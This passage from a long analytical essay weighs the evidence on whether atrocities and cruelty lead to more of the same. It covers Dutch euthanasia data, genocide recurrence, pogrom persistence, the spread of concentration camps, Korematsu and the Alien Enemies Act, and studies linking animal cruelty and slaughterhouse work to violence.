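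In the dispute over euthanasia, critics warned that if doctors could end the lives of patients who asked to die, they would also end the lives of patients who hadn't asked. In the Netherlands, these non-voluntary cases fell from 0.8% of deaths in 1990 to 0.2% in 2010, according to a leading researcher cited by Dignity in Dying, a group that campaigns for legal assisted dying, in *Netherlands non-voluntary euthanasia has decreased since law change*. But Dutch courts had tolerated voluntary euthanasia since before 1990, so these figures don't cover the period when it first became accepted. A writer quoted by ProCon, a website about public controversies, found no evidence that non-voluntary cases were more common there than in other Western countries. Jochemsen and Keown (1999), in *Voluntary euthanasia under control?*, concluded that the Dutch practice was still "beyond effective control",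 but poor control doesn't prove that legal euthanasia caused more non-voluntary deaths. The legal practice did grow in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, where voluntary euthanasia rose from 1.9% of deaths in 2007 to 4.6% in 2013, according to *Euthanasia in Belgium and the Netherlands*. There is no sign in the Dutch figures that legal euthanasia leads to the killing of patients who haven't asked to die.

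## Has caging people led to more people being caged?

Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to cage people, so they have to compare places with a history of mass cruelty to places without one. Most of the statistical work is about killing or slavery rather than imprisonment alone, but it still bears on whether a society that does something terrible to one group becomes more likely to do it again.

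### Genocide after genocide

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government or a rival authority later tried to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group. Harff counts political groups, although the UN Genocide Convention leaves them out.

Harff compared these 35 crises with the other 91 and found six risk factors. One was an earlier genocide in the same country since 1955, which multiplied the odds of a new one by about 3.4. For a country in crisis with none of the six factors, Harff's model gives a 2.8% chance of genocide, and an earlier genocide alone raises that to about 9%. In an autocracy with a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, little foreign trade and a violent recent past, an earlier genocide raises the chance from 52% to 79%.

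If the whole of that last difference were causal, p would be 27 percentage points, a huge effect. Harff attributes the difference to habituation, meaning that leaders and security forces who have used mass killing successfully get used to dealing with opponents that way. The study's design gives this explanation some support. Harff compared countries in crisis only with one another, so the result doesn't come from comparing a country like Rwanda with a stable one like Canada. The model also allows for differences in ideology, type of government and past upheaval.

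The link could still be due to chance. If earlier genocides made no difference, a link at least this strong would appear about 9% of the time, and 11% or 17% of the time in two other versions of the model. Countries with an earlier genocide may also differ in ways that Harff didn't measure, such as how brutally they train their soldiers. Harff reran the model with only the first genocide in each country and got much the same results overall, but this doesn't test for habituation, because a country's first genocide has no earlier one to cause it.

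The individual cases are more informative about causes. Hutus in Burundi were victims three times, and Tutsis in Rwanda, Kurds in Iraq and southerners in Sudan were each victims twice, possibly because killers rarely destroy a whole group, so survivors remain when the next crisis comes. That can't explain the five countries, including China and Indonesia, where the second episode had different victims. Habituation could explain those, but so could a regime that was ruthless from the start.

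Uganda is the clearest case of one atrocity leading to another. Idi Amin's government killed tens or hundreds of thousands of people before it fell in 1979. Milton Obote returned to power the next year, and his government encouraged reprisals against ethnic groups it regarded as loyal to Amin. The killers were now Amin's opponents, so habituation isn't a good explanation, but his crimes gave them a motive for revenge. Harff's statistics don't capture this link because they count the two episodes as one, since they were less than two years apart.

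Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, tested Harff's model with more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustment. Hazlett also lists prior genocide among the warning signs "previously thought to be important". The US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College now publish a yearly ranking of countries by their risk of new mass killing. A country's past can help forecast new killings even if past killings don't cause them.

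### Six hundred years of pogroms

When the plague reached Germany in 1348, people accused Jews of poisoning the wells. Many towns murdered their Jewish residents, while others left them alone. *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), by the economists Voigtländer and Voth, compares what happened in 325 of these towns nearly six centuries later.

| | Towns with a plague pogrom | Towns without one |
|---|---|---|
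| Had a pogrom in the 1920s | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Average Nazi vote in May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Deportations per 100 Jewish residents | 35.6 | 24.2 |
| Had a synagogue attacked in 1938 | 93.8% | 79.1% |

The pattern held among towns only about twenty miles apart, and after allowing for each town's size and religious make-up. But the first row depends on very few pogroms, in 19 of 232 towns against 1 of 88, so one more in the second group would have halved the ratio. The plague pogroms also leave most of the variation between towns unexplained.

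This is impressive evidence that hatred can last, but much weaker evidence that violence causes violence, which Voigtländer and Voth don't claim. They use the plague pogroms as a sign of how hostile a town already was. Towns that killed their Jews during the plague had attacked them about 1.5 times as often as other towns before it, so at least some of the hostility came first. A few places celebrated their crimes, which may have helped the hatred last. Deggendorf in Bavaria held a yearly festival for its 1337 pogrom until 1968.

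The hatred didn't last everywhere. In the trading cities of the Hanseatic League in northern Germany, towns that had a plague pogrom were no more antisemitic in the twentieth century than towns that didn't. The link was also weaker in southern towns that were open to trade, and in cities that had grown quickly since 1750. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that newcomers interrupted the passing of attitudes from parents to children. In most of the other towns, so few people moved in before 1820 that many residents in the 1920s probably had ancestors there in 1350.

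The link with Nazi votes had also disappeared by 1933. The party had played down its antisemitism after 1928 and won millions of new voters during the Depression. Medieval hatred may help explain where its early supporters lived, but it doesn't explain how the party became popular enough to take power and build camps.

### What slavery left behind

Slaveholders in the United States held nearly four million people in 1860. *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) found that white people who now live in Southern counties where slaves were a larger share of the population in 1860 are more likely to be Republicans, oppose affirmative action and express resentment towards Black people. It argues that the size of today's Black population doesn't explain these differences.

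In their explanation, emancipation gave white landowners economic and political reasons to promote racism, because they had lost their captive workforce and faced Black men who could vote. White families then passed that racism on to their children. If this is right, slavery caused later harm by creating people with something to gain from further oppression. Bateman and Schickler re-examined whether the years after the Civil War were the turning point. If white people in these counties were already more hostile before the war, slavery may have shaped their attitudes more directly.

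Soon after 1865, the same landowners' interests led to people being held captive again, which is much closer to caging than resentment in a survey is. Southern states passed vagrancy laws that let the police arrest Black people for having no job, then leased the convicts to plantations, mines and railways. This was legal because the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery "except as a punishment for crime". Alabama was the last state to stop leasing convicts, in 1928.

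Convict leasing is good evidence for the causal claim because we can trace the steps. Employers who had depended on forced labour wanted more of it, and officials supplied it from the population that had been enslaved, often for the same kind of work. The system probably wouldn't have developed in a region that had never had slavery. But it held only a small fraction of the number of people held in slavery, so even in this case the total number of captives fell enormously.

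### Are these patterns real?

Neighbouring places tend to be alike. If hatred of Jews and medieval pogroms were both more common in one part of Germany for unrelated reasons, a comparison of hundreds of towns could make them look closely connected. A statistical test that counts each town as independent evidence will make the result look far more certain than it is.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated 250 towns and gave each one two unrelated numbers, with nearby towns getting similar values. A test that ignored this similarity found a "significant" link between the two numbers in 38% of trials, when it should have found one in about 5%.

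They then rechecked one main result from each of 30 well-known studies that trace modern differences to the distant past. Only two results were still significant at the usual 5% level. The probability of getting such a strong link by chance rose from 1.2% to 7% for Voigtländer and Voth, and from 1.3% to 20% for Acharya and colleagues. In Kelly's earlier paper *Understanding Persistence*, simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the effects by more than half.

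Conley and Kelly say they are not disproving any particular study. A large effect can fail their test if the data are too patchy to measure it precisely, and they checked only one result from each study. The pogrom study holds up fairly well, since 7% is a narrow miss on a demanding test and the comparisons between close neighbours show the same pattern. The slavery study holds up less well, and we shouldn't rely much on its survey results unless other evidence supports them.

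### How the camps spread

Historians can sometimes do what these statistics can't, which is to trace who copied whom.

In 1896 the Spanish general Valeriano Weyler was fighting rebels in Cuba who got their food and recruits from the countryside. He ordered the rural population into fortified towns, where hunger and disease probably killed more than 100,000 people. The American press called him "the Butcher", and President McKinley told Congress that the policy was "extermination", not civilised warfare. The United States went to war with Spain in 1898 and took over the Philippines, where it was soon fighting rebels too. By the end of 1901 the American general J. Franklin Bell was ordering the people of Batangas province into guarded zones, and thousands of them died.

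From 1900, the British did something similar in South Africa. They burned the farms of the Boers, the Dutch-speaking settlers they were fighting, and moved the women and children into camps. About 28,000 Boers died in these camps, most of them children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate ones. British critics took the name "concentration camps" from Cuba.

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, General Lothar von Trotha drove the rebellious Herero people into the desert in 1904 and ordered his men to shoot any who stayed in the colony. The government in Berlin overruled him and told him to set up *Konzentrationslager*, a translation of the British term "concentration camps". The army used the prisoners as forced labour. 7,682 of them died by the army's own count, nearly half of those it held.

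That makes four empires in under ten years. The historian Jonathan Hyslop argues that the idea spread because armies had become more professional and studied one another's campaigns, and because newspapers spread news quickly around the world. Iain Smith and Andreas Stucki put more weight on local conditions. Each army was fighting guerrillas who lived among civilians, and separating the two is an obvious tactic. Spain had already tried it on a smaller scale in the Cuban war that began in 1868.

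Both explanations are probably partly right. The borrowed name shows that officials knew about the earlier camps, but not that they would have treated civilians better without the example. In Trotha's case, the alternative to the camps was shooting everyone. Weyler's camps may have made the later ones somewhat more likely, or may mainly have affected what people called them.

Public anger helped, but only after the camps existed. Emily Hobhouse, a British campaigner, visited the Boer camps in 1901 and reported on the starving children. The government sent a commission of women to investigate, officials improved the food and sanitation, and the death rate fell sharply. But American outrage about Cuba didn't stop an American general from copying Weyler in the Philippines three years after the war with Spain.

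### From Namibia to Dachau?

Historians disagree about whether Germany's colonial camps led to the Nazi ones. Jürgen Zimmerer argues that the war against the Herero broke a taboo by showing Germans that a state could set out to destroy a whole people. Benjamin Madley points to personal links. For example, Franz Ritter von Epp fought the Herero and later governed Bavaria for the Nazis, and Hermann Göring's father had been the first imperial commissioner of German South West Africa.

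Robert Gerwarth and Stephan Malinowski reply that Britain, France and other powers also committed atrocities in their colonies but never built anything like Auschwitz. They think the First World War and what followed it matter far more. Nikolaus Wachsmann, who wrote a history of the Nazi camps, traces the early ones mostly to the discipline of German prisons and barracks. The careers of a few men are weak evidence, since any German government in the 1930s would have included people with colonial connections.

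Nazi leaders found the British camps useful as an excuse, but Göring hardly needed the precedent to decide to lock up his opponents. When the British ambassador Nevile Henderson complained to him about concentration camps, Göring fetched an encyclopedia and showed him an entry that said the British had used them first in South Africa.

There is much better evidence that the first Nazi camps led to later ones. The SS, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, opened Dachau in March 1933 for political prisoners, mostly communists. Within about two years the regime had crushed its opponents and released most of the prisoners, and the whole camp system held fewer than 5,000 people. Some officials wanted to close the system. Wachsmann describes how Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, persuaded Hitler to keep it, then found new people to put in it, including beggars, gay men and repeat offenders.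 After the pogrom of November 1938 the SS sent more than 25,000 Jewish men to camps that already had fences, guards and rules. By January 1945 the system held over 700,000 prisoners.

The SS had an interest in keeping its camps, and having them made each new round of arrests easier. The war and Nazi ideology drove most of the growth, and a regime that wanted to imprison Jews in 1938 would have found somewhere to put them. But it could hardly have held so many people within days if it had closed Dachau and the other camps in 1935.

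### The loaded weapon

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt let the army remove anyone it chose from large parts of the American West. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, roughly two-thirds of them US citizens, and most spent years in camps. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, refused to leave his home and was convicted. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three.

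Justice Robert Jackson's dissent is a classic slippery slope argument. He wrote that a military order ends with the emergency, but a court that approves the order turns it into a principle. The principle then "lies about like a loaded weapon", ready for any official who can plausibly claim an urgent need.

Jackson could point to a slippery slope that had already happened. Eighteen months earlier, in *Hirabayashi v. United States*, the Court had upheld a night-time curfew for Japanese Americans and said that it was deciding nothing else. Jackson had voted for that ruling. Now the majority cited it as a reason to let the army force people out of their homes, and Jackson wrote that the principle had moved "from support of mild measures to very harsh ones." The justices might have ruled for the army anyway, since most of them were reluctant to interfere in a war. But the curfew case gave them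 a precedent to cite and removed the easiest argument against ruling that way.

In 1950, early in the Korean War, Congress passed a law that let the government detain suspected spies and saboteurs without trial in an emergency. The government prepared six sites but never used them. One was Tule Lake in California, which had been one of the largest camps for Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Japanese Americans, including some who had been held in the wartime camps, led a campaign against the law. In 1971, Congress repealed it and banned the detention of citizens unless an Act of Congress allows it.

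A judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983, and in 1988 Congress apologised and gave each surviving internee $20,000. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel to the United States from several mostly Muslim countries. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the majority opinion that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided", but Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court was using "the same dangerous logic" again. Roberts thought the comparison unfair because the ban applied to foreigners seeking entry and didn't lock up citizens because of their race.

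### The Alien Enemies Act

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798, an older law, has proved easier to reuse. It lets the president detain and deport citizens of an enemy country during a declared war, or during an "invasion or predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government. Roosevelt used it during the Second World War to hold thousands of Japanese, German and Italian citizens, separately from the mass removal that Korematsu resisted.

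In March 2025 President Trump became the first president to use the Alien Enemies Act outside a declared war. He claimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States on behalf of Venezuela's government. Officials flew more than 130 Venezuelan men to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador without giving them a chance to show they weren't members. El Salvador held them for four months, then sent them to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange.

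The government's lawyers relied on *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948) and didn't need *Korematsu*. In *Ludecke*, the Supreme Court let President Truman deport a German under the Act three years after the fighting had ended, and held that judges had very little power to review such decisions. Jackson, who had warned about the loaded weapon, was in the five-to-four majority.

The courts have been less obliging than they were in 1944:

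- In April 2025 the Supreme Court lifted a judge's nationwide block on the deportations, by five votes to four, because the men should have sued where the government was holding them. All nine justices agreed that detainees must have notice and a chance to go to court.
- In May it ruled that 24 hours' notice, with no information about how to object, was not enough.
- In September a federal appeals court in New Orleans held, by two votes to one, that there was no invasion or predatory incursion. The full court set that decision aside so that all its judges could hear the case, which they did in January 2026.
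- In December 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the government had denied due process to the men it sent to El Salvador. In February 2026 he ordered it to help some of them return to pursue their cases.

The wartime use of the Act clearly made it easier to use in 2025, because it produced the ruling that the government's lawyers cited. It is hard to say how much easier, since the law would have been in force anyway and a president determined to deport these men could have tried other laws. The memory of the camps also made it harder, because Japanese American groups were among the first to protest and judges knew that *Korematsu* had been discredited.

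A detention camp on an old internment site isn't necessarily there because of the earlier internment. In August 2025 the US government opened a huge immigration detention camp at Fort Bliss, a Texas army base that had held Japanese immigrants during the Second World War. The army has run the base since the nineteenth century, and it would have had the same empty land near the border even if nobody had been interned there.

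### Reactions against atrocity

The abolition of slavery shows that caging people doesn't always make more caging likely. Slavery had rich defenders, laws that protected it and centuries of habit behind it, yet Britain abolished it in most of its empire in the 1830s, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. No country now allows people to own slaves. In Haiti the enslaved people freed themselves by force. Elsewhere, abolitionists used the cruelty of slavery as their best argument, publishing diagrams of slave ships and the memoirs of people who had escaped.

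The Holocaust also led to new international protections. The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in December 1948 and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights a day later. The Fourth Geneva Convention followed in 1949. It lets a country intern foreign civilians in wartime only if the country's security makes this absolutely necessary, and it requires regular reviews of each case. Weyler and Kitchener, the British commander in South Africa, had faced no such treaty.

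It is much harder to show that these laws have prevented anything. According to History & Policy, "never again" became a common slogan after the Holocaust, but mass killings continued. Harff counted nearly 50 genocides and political mass murders between the Second World War and 2001, with at least 12 million victims. There might have been more without the treaties, but we can't observe a world that never adopted them. Harff tested whether a crisis was less likely to lead to genocide in countries that belonged to more international organisations, and found no clear effect. It was less likely to in countries that traded more, perhaps because their leaders had more to lose.

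Some of the strongest reactions came after the people responsible had lost power. Germany built its post-war constitution around human dignity while occupied by the countries that had defeated it. The Confederacy's slaves went free after it lost a war. The Turkish state still refuses to use the word genocide for the killing of around a million Armenians by its Ottoman rulers from 1915. We would expect this difference from Harff's idea of habituation, because leaders learn to rely on violence when it succeeds. But defeat isn't essential. The United States won its war with Japan and still apologised for locking people up, although the apology took 46 years and many of those people had died by then.

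## Does harming animals make people more likely to harm people?

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that we have duties only to beings with reason, and so none to animals, but he still condemned cruelty to them. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that a man who treats animals violently dulls his sympathy for their pain, which weakens a feeling that helps him treat people well. Philosophers call the duty to be kind to animals an indirect duty, because we owe it to human beings, including ourselves.

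In his lectures, Kant discussed a man who shoots his faithful dog once it is too old to be useful. On Kant's view, the man damages his own humanity but doesn't wrong the dog. Kant also told his students about engravings by William Hogarth in which a boy who torments animals grows up to be a murderer. He believed that England kept butchers off juries because their work had made them callous about death.

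### Why should there be any spillover?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined someone who thinks people may do anything they like to animals, and who always keeps the line between animals and people clearly in mind. He was puzzled why killing animals would make that person more likely to kill people, since someone who enjoys hitting baseballs doesn't become more likely to hit heads. "Do butchers commit more murders?" he asked, meaning more than other people who have knives around. Nozick thought that animals do matter morally, but that a supposed effect on how we treat people was a poor explanation of why. He accepted that only evidence could show whether the effect exists.

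Kant could answer that a baseball shows no signs of pain. He thought that animals behave in ways that resemble human behaviour and so arouse some of the same feelings. A man who tortures a dog has to ignore signs of pain much like those he would see in a child, and he may get better at ignoring them with practice, whatever he believes about the moral status of dogs. Believing in Nozick's clear line between animals and people protects people only if the man still acts on that belief when he is angry or drunk, and a man who hits his wife usually knows that she is a person.

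This answer makes Kant's position harder to defend, though. If a dog's cries affect us because its pain is like a child's, it seems odd to insist that the pain doesn't matter in itself. Kant's argument also makes the case against cruelty depend on psychology. If kicking dogs calmed people and made them gentler with children, that would be a reason to kick dogs. A Kantian can reply that cruelty violates a duty to oneself even if nobody else suffers for it, but this reply no longer relies on the claim that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people.

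### What cruelty predicts

People have long believed that those who harm animals go on to harm humans. Lockwood, then a vice president of the Humane Society of the United States, and the psychologist Frank Ascione collected nearly fifty texts from two centuries that connect cruelty to animals with crime or violence. Early tests gave the idea less support. In 1963 the psychiatrist John Macdonald proposed that attacks on small animals, fire-setting and bed-wetting were early signs of extreme violence. In his controlled study five years later, violent patients were not significantly more likely than non-violent ones to have abused animals.

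Arnold Arluke and colleagues published a better-known test in 1999. They compared the criminal records of 153 people who had abused animals in Massachusetts with those of 153 similar neighbours. The MSPCA, the animal protection society that prosecuted the abusers, gives the main results on its web page *About the Link*. The abusers were five times as likely as the neighbours to have been violent towards people, but also four times as likely to have committed property crimes and three times as likely to have been drunk or disorderly.

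If people moved from harming animals to harming humans, the animal cruelty should usually have come first. Arluke and colleagues found that it was no more likely to come before violence against people than after it. The finding isn't conclusive, because it relies on criminal records, which would miss the kind of childhood cruelty that Hogarth drew. A boy who tortures a cat at nine is unlikely to get a criminal record for it.

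The criminologist Glenn Walters instead asked whether cruelty to animals is linked to violence in particular. In 2013 he combined 14 studies and found that violent prisoners and patients were more likely than non-violent ones to have been cruel to animals. But the two groups may have differed in other ways. When he combined five other studies, animal cruelty was as closely linked to non-violent crime as to violent crime, at least among males and in mixed-sex groups.

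Some of the best evidence comes from following the same people over time. Walters (2013), in *Testing the direct, indirect, and moderated effects of childhood animal cruelty*, used data on 1,336 young offenders interviewed up to 11 times. Childhood cruelty to animals predicted later crimes for money just as well as later violence, after allowing for age, race, sex and early behaviour problems.

Walters takes this as evidence that cruelty to animals doesn't prepare people specifically for violence. The finding is less of a problem for Kant, who said that such cruelty makes people hard in their dealings with others, since that hardness could show in nonviolent crimes like burglary too. Walters also found that callousness and hostility helped to explain the link between cruelty and later crime, which is close to what Kant described, but people may be cruel to animals because they are already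 callous.

### Bullies, frogs and the newest studies

Offenders aren't typical of the population, so *Juveniles and Animal Abuse in Finland* (Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen, 2024) used a national survey of 5,674 pupils, mostly aged 15 or 16. About 5% said they had hurt an animal on purpose. The victims were most often fish, lizards or frogs, then pets or farm animals.

Each form of bullying a pupil had done, in person or online, multiplied the odds of having hurt an animal by 1.89. Each extra type of property crime multiplied the odds by 1.22, and each extra type of violent offence by only 1.06, which could easily be chance. Violent pupils may still have been crueller to animals than other pupils, because the comparison already allowed for bullying, theft and attitudes to animals, which may have left little for violence to explain.

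The result for bullying makes sense, because a bully and someone who tortures frogs both pick on a victim who can't fight back. But it comes from a single survey, so it can't show which behaviour started first. And some of the pupils who had hurt animals still had sympathy for them. About a third said it made them sad when people hurt animals.

Other recent work hasn't settled whether harming animals leads people to harm other people. *The animal cruelty-delinquency relationship* (Walters, 2024) treats progression from animal cruelty to violence as one of three rival explanations. *From Childhood to Early Adulthood* (Schweiger, 2026) analysed a single year of US crime records, which can't show what an offender did next. *Animal Cruelty's Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024), a fact sheet from the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has reason to stress the dangers of cruelty, says that animal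 cruelty usually occurs alongside other antisocial behaviour and doesn't always come first.

### Predicting violence and causing it

Few researchers doubt that cruelty to animals and violence to people tend to go together. *Five years of veterinary forensic necropsies in the Netherlands* (2026) calls the association consistent. A social worker who finds an injured dog in a house has good reason to check on the children, whatever explains the association. But if a violent father has made his son violent to both animals and people, stopping the boy from hurting the dog may do nothing to protect people from him.

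McEwen, Moffitt and Arseneault (2014), in *Is Childhood Cruelty to Animals a Marker for Physical Maltreatment*, studied 2,232 British children aged 5 to 12, 9% of whom had been cruel to animals according to their mothers. At that rate, 90 of every 1,000 children would have been cruel to animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the other 910 later commit a serious violent crime, and that the cruel children are five times as likely to. We would then expect about 9 violent adults who had been cruel to animals and 18 who had not.

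Even with five times the risk, 81 of the 90 cruel children never commit a serious violent crime. If their cruelty caused all of the extra risk, preventing it would mean about 7 fewer violent adults out of 27. The studies so far don't show how much of the extra risk it caused, so the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 7. But cruelty is linked just as strongly with theft, which suggests that much of the association comes from something more general than learning to be violent.

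Sometimes an offender threatens or harms an animal because he already intends to hurt a person. Addington explains in American University's *Exploring "The Link"* that abusers can threaten to harm a pet to control a partner. A man who hurts his girlfriend's dog to frighten her is already attacking her, so his cruelty to the dog isn't what led to his violence against people.

The type of harm also seems to matter. *Understanding the differences between intentional animal cruelty and neglect* (Addington, 2022) examined more than 8,700 animal cruelty offences in FBI data. About one in five incidents of intentional cruelty involved another crime, and almost 40% of those other crimes were violence against a person. Only 3% of neglect incidents involved any other crime. Keeping hens in battery cages is more like neglect than torture in this respect, since the farmer wants the eggs and gains nothing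 from the hens' pain. Police records only capture crimes that came to light together, but they give little reason to expect a farmer who cages hens to be as likely to commit other crimes as someone who is intentionally cruel to animals.

All these studies are about behaviour that is illegal or that most people condemn. Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen's definition of animal abuse leaves out farming and hunting, however much the animals suffer. A teenager who tortures a frog is breaking a rule that most of his classmates accept, and people who break one such rule often break others. Slaughterhouse workers break no such rule by killing pigs, so if they also became more violent, that would be better evidence for Kant.

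### Slaughterhouses and crime

Upton Sinclair wrote in *The Jungle*, his early-1900s novel about the Chicago stockyards, that men who crack animals' heads all day "seem to get into the habit" and practise on their friends and families.

American slaughterhouses have since moved to the countryside, and crime has sometimes risen sharply where they opened. *Spill-Over From 'The Jungle' Into the Larger Community* (Fitzgerald, 2006) gives the example of Finney County, Kansas, where violent crime rose by 130% after two plants arrived, while the population grew by 33%. But a new plant also brings in young men without their families, strains the housing supply and has constant staff turnover. Any factory with the same effects might also raise crime.

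Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, tried to separate the effect of the killing from other influences on crime. They studied 581 rural counties from 1994 to 2002, all in states with "right-to-work" laws, which limit the power of unions, because most slaughterhouses had moved to such states. They compared each county with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything that doesn't change, such as its location. They also allowed for unemployment, poverty, migration, ethnic make-up, population density and the number of young men.

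Then they compared slaughterhouses with five other industries: steel forging, truck trailers, metal parts for cars, sign-making and industrial laundries. These shared features such as low pay, repetitive or dangerous work and many immigrant workers, but didn't involve killing animals.

An average slaughterhouse, with 175 workers, added about 3% to a combined scale of arrests for several crimes and about 4% to a similar scale of crimes reported to the police. None of the other five industries had a significant effect on either scale. This looks like good support for Sinclair.

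The results for individual crimes are much less tidy. Fitzgerald and colleagues give the effect of each extra worker as a ratio. Compounding these ratios for a slaughterhouse with 175 workers gives the following changes:

| | 1994–1997 | 1994–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | +8% | −11% |
| Arrests for violent crime | +4% | −10% |
| Arrests for rape | +1% (not significant) | +6% |
| Arrests for other sex offences | +1% (not significant) | +4% |
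| Rapes reported to the police | 0% (not significant) | −11% |

Over the full nine years, more slaughterhouse jobs went with more arrests for rape and other sex offences, but with fewer arrests overall, fewer arrests for violence and fewer reported rapes. If the work made men more likely to commit rape, we would expect reports to rise too. Victims in these towns may have been less willing to go to the police, or the police may have become better at making arrests, but we can't tell from the study. More jobs in industrial laundries, by contrast, went with more arrests overall during the same period.

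Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the change after 1997 to the Census Bureau, which began counting very small slaughterhouses that process animals for their owners. This explanation is hard to accept because most of the added businesses had between one and four workers, and they counted workers, not businesses. Average slaughterhouse employment per county rose only from 63 to 65 that year.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. They write that 4,000 slaughterhouse workers would increase total arrests by about 2%, but the ratio they report for 1994–1997, compounded over that many workers, gives about six times as many arrests. Neither figure is a sensible guide to arrests in a town with a very large plant.

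*The Slaughterhouse, Social Disorganization, And Violent Crime In Rural Communities* (Jacques, 2015) also found more arrests for rape in counties with a slaughterhouse. *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment* (Slade and Alleyne, 2021), a review of this research, puts the difference at 166%, and reports 22% more arrests overall and 90% more for offences against the family. Fitzgerald and colleagues, by contrast, had found a fall in family offences. Jacques found no significant difference for murder or other violent crime. The study compared 248 counties using data from 2000 alone, so any other lasting difference between the two groups of counties could affect the result.

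### A study that found no effect

In *Measuring the Impact of Meat Packing and Processing Facilities*, by contrast, Artz, Orazem and Otto (2005) found no significant effect of the meat industry on violent or property crime, including when they looked at slaughterhouses separately. They studied 858 rural counties in the American Midwest from 1990 to 2000 to see whether crime grew faster where the industry provided a larger share of local jobs. They also matched counties that had meat plants with similar ones that didn't.

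The National Pork Producers Council paid for part of this research, but a bigger problem is that the crime estimates are so imprecise. For violent crime, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 18% for every 1% increase in the industry's share of jobs. A study this imprecise would have missed any realistic effect, so its failure to find one is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

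Artz and colleagues show why stories about individual towns can mislead. In Louisa County, Iowa, which had a meatpacking plant, violent crime rose by 56% in the 1980s, but it also rose by 49% in Iowa as a whole and by an average of 168% in seven counties that lost their plants. The researchers found that wages grew more slowly where the meat industry expanded. If crime does rise in such places, low pay could be part of the reason.

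None of these studies identifies who committed the crimes. A rise in rape arrests could be due to slaughterhouse workers, other newcomers or existing residents. Two studies found a link between slaughterhouses and rape arrests, which deserves a proper investigation, but the evidence that slaughterhouses make their towns more violent in general is weak.

### What the work does to the workers

Studies of slaughterhouse workers themselves come closer to Kant's claim. Slade and Alleyne found 14 studies that met their criteria, including the two on crime. Overall, the workers had worse mental health than comparison groups, with more depression and anxiety in particular.

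Estimates of how much worse slaughterhouse workers' mental health is vary widely. In one American study of women who processed poultry, 48% had symptoms of depression, compared with 20% of other working women. In another American study, 4.4% of slaughterhouse workers had serious psychological distress, compared with 3.6% of the general population, and 81% reported no distress. In a Danish study, slaughterhouse workers had lower well-being than people in 44 other jobs. Janitors and home care workers did not show the same gap, though experts rated their jobs as similarly dirty and low in prestige, so the stigma of dirty work is probably not the whole explanation.

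One Turkish study comes close to testing Nozick's remark about butchers. It found more anger and hostility among 43 slaughterhouse workers than among butchers, who cut up animals that someone else has killed. An Australian study found that slaughterhouse workers were more prone to aggression than farmers. But the workers who handled carcasses were the most aggressive, followed by those on the kill floor. The study included only 26 workers, so this difference may be due to chance.

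Some slaughterhouse workers say the job changed them. For *Slaughtering for a living*, Victor and Barnard (2016) interviewed 13 men who worked on a slaughter floor in South Africa. The men spoke of shock and guilt after their first kill, and some had recurring nightmares. Some learned to shut off their feelings or became more aggressive, while others relied on their families or their religion. Some described problems at home, including violence.

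These accounts suggest two ways in which killing animals could lead to violence against people. One is Kant's, in which a man stops feeling anything for animals and then feels less for people. The other is trauma, in which killing animals distresses him so much that he drinks to cope and becomes violent towards his family. A man who has nightmares about the animals he kills has not lost his sympathy for them. *Traumatic Stress of Frontline Workers in Culling Livestock Animals in South Korea* (Park, Chun and Joo, 2020) surveyed workers who had killed farm animals to control disease, and found that three-quarters of those who answered were at high risk of mental health problems. Their distress is a serious harm even if they never hurt anyone.

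The difference matters for Nozick's objection. A clear belief that animals don't count might protect a worker from trauma, because he would see nothing to feel guilty about. But the same belief might also make it easier for him to stop responding to their pain, which is what Kant feared.

Slade and Alleyne warn that slaughterhouse work may not be the cause of these problems. The jobs are badly paid and often in poor areas, and people with criminal records or mental health problems may have few alternatives. The workers also face injuries, noise, cold and long shifts, which could make anyone miserable even if the job involved no killing. To find out, researchers would have to follow new workers for years alongside similar people in other jobs, and Slade and Alleyne say that slaughterhouse owners are often reluctant to let them in.

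### People who only buy the eggs

Most people who pay for hen cages never see one. A woman who buys a box of eggs doesn't see or hear the hens suffer, so she gets none of the practice in ignoring suffering that worried Kant, and she doesn't have the nightmares either. None of the studies above tested people like her, and neither mechanism gives much reason to expect that buying eggs will make her violent.

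If harming farm animals does make people violent, the effect should be concentrated among the few people who do it. Fitzgerald and colleagues report about 142,000 workers in American slaughterhouses other than poultry plants, or roughly one American in 2,000. If the work doubled their rate of violence, and they would otherwise have been as violent as the average person, violence in the country would rise by about 0.05%. That would matter a great deal to the workers' families, but it wouldn't transform society. Egg farms also need few workers for the number of hens they hold, and most of the work is feeding hens and collecting eggs rather than killing.

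National trends don't suggest a large effect on consumers either. By the FBI's figures, the rate of violent crime in the United States fell by about half between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, while Americans ate more and more chicken, nearly all of it from intensive farms. Crime has many causes, and it might have fallen further if people had eaten less meat. But if paying for animals to suffer made ordinary people much more violent, so large a fall would be surprising.

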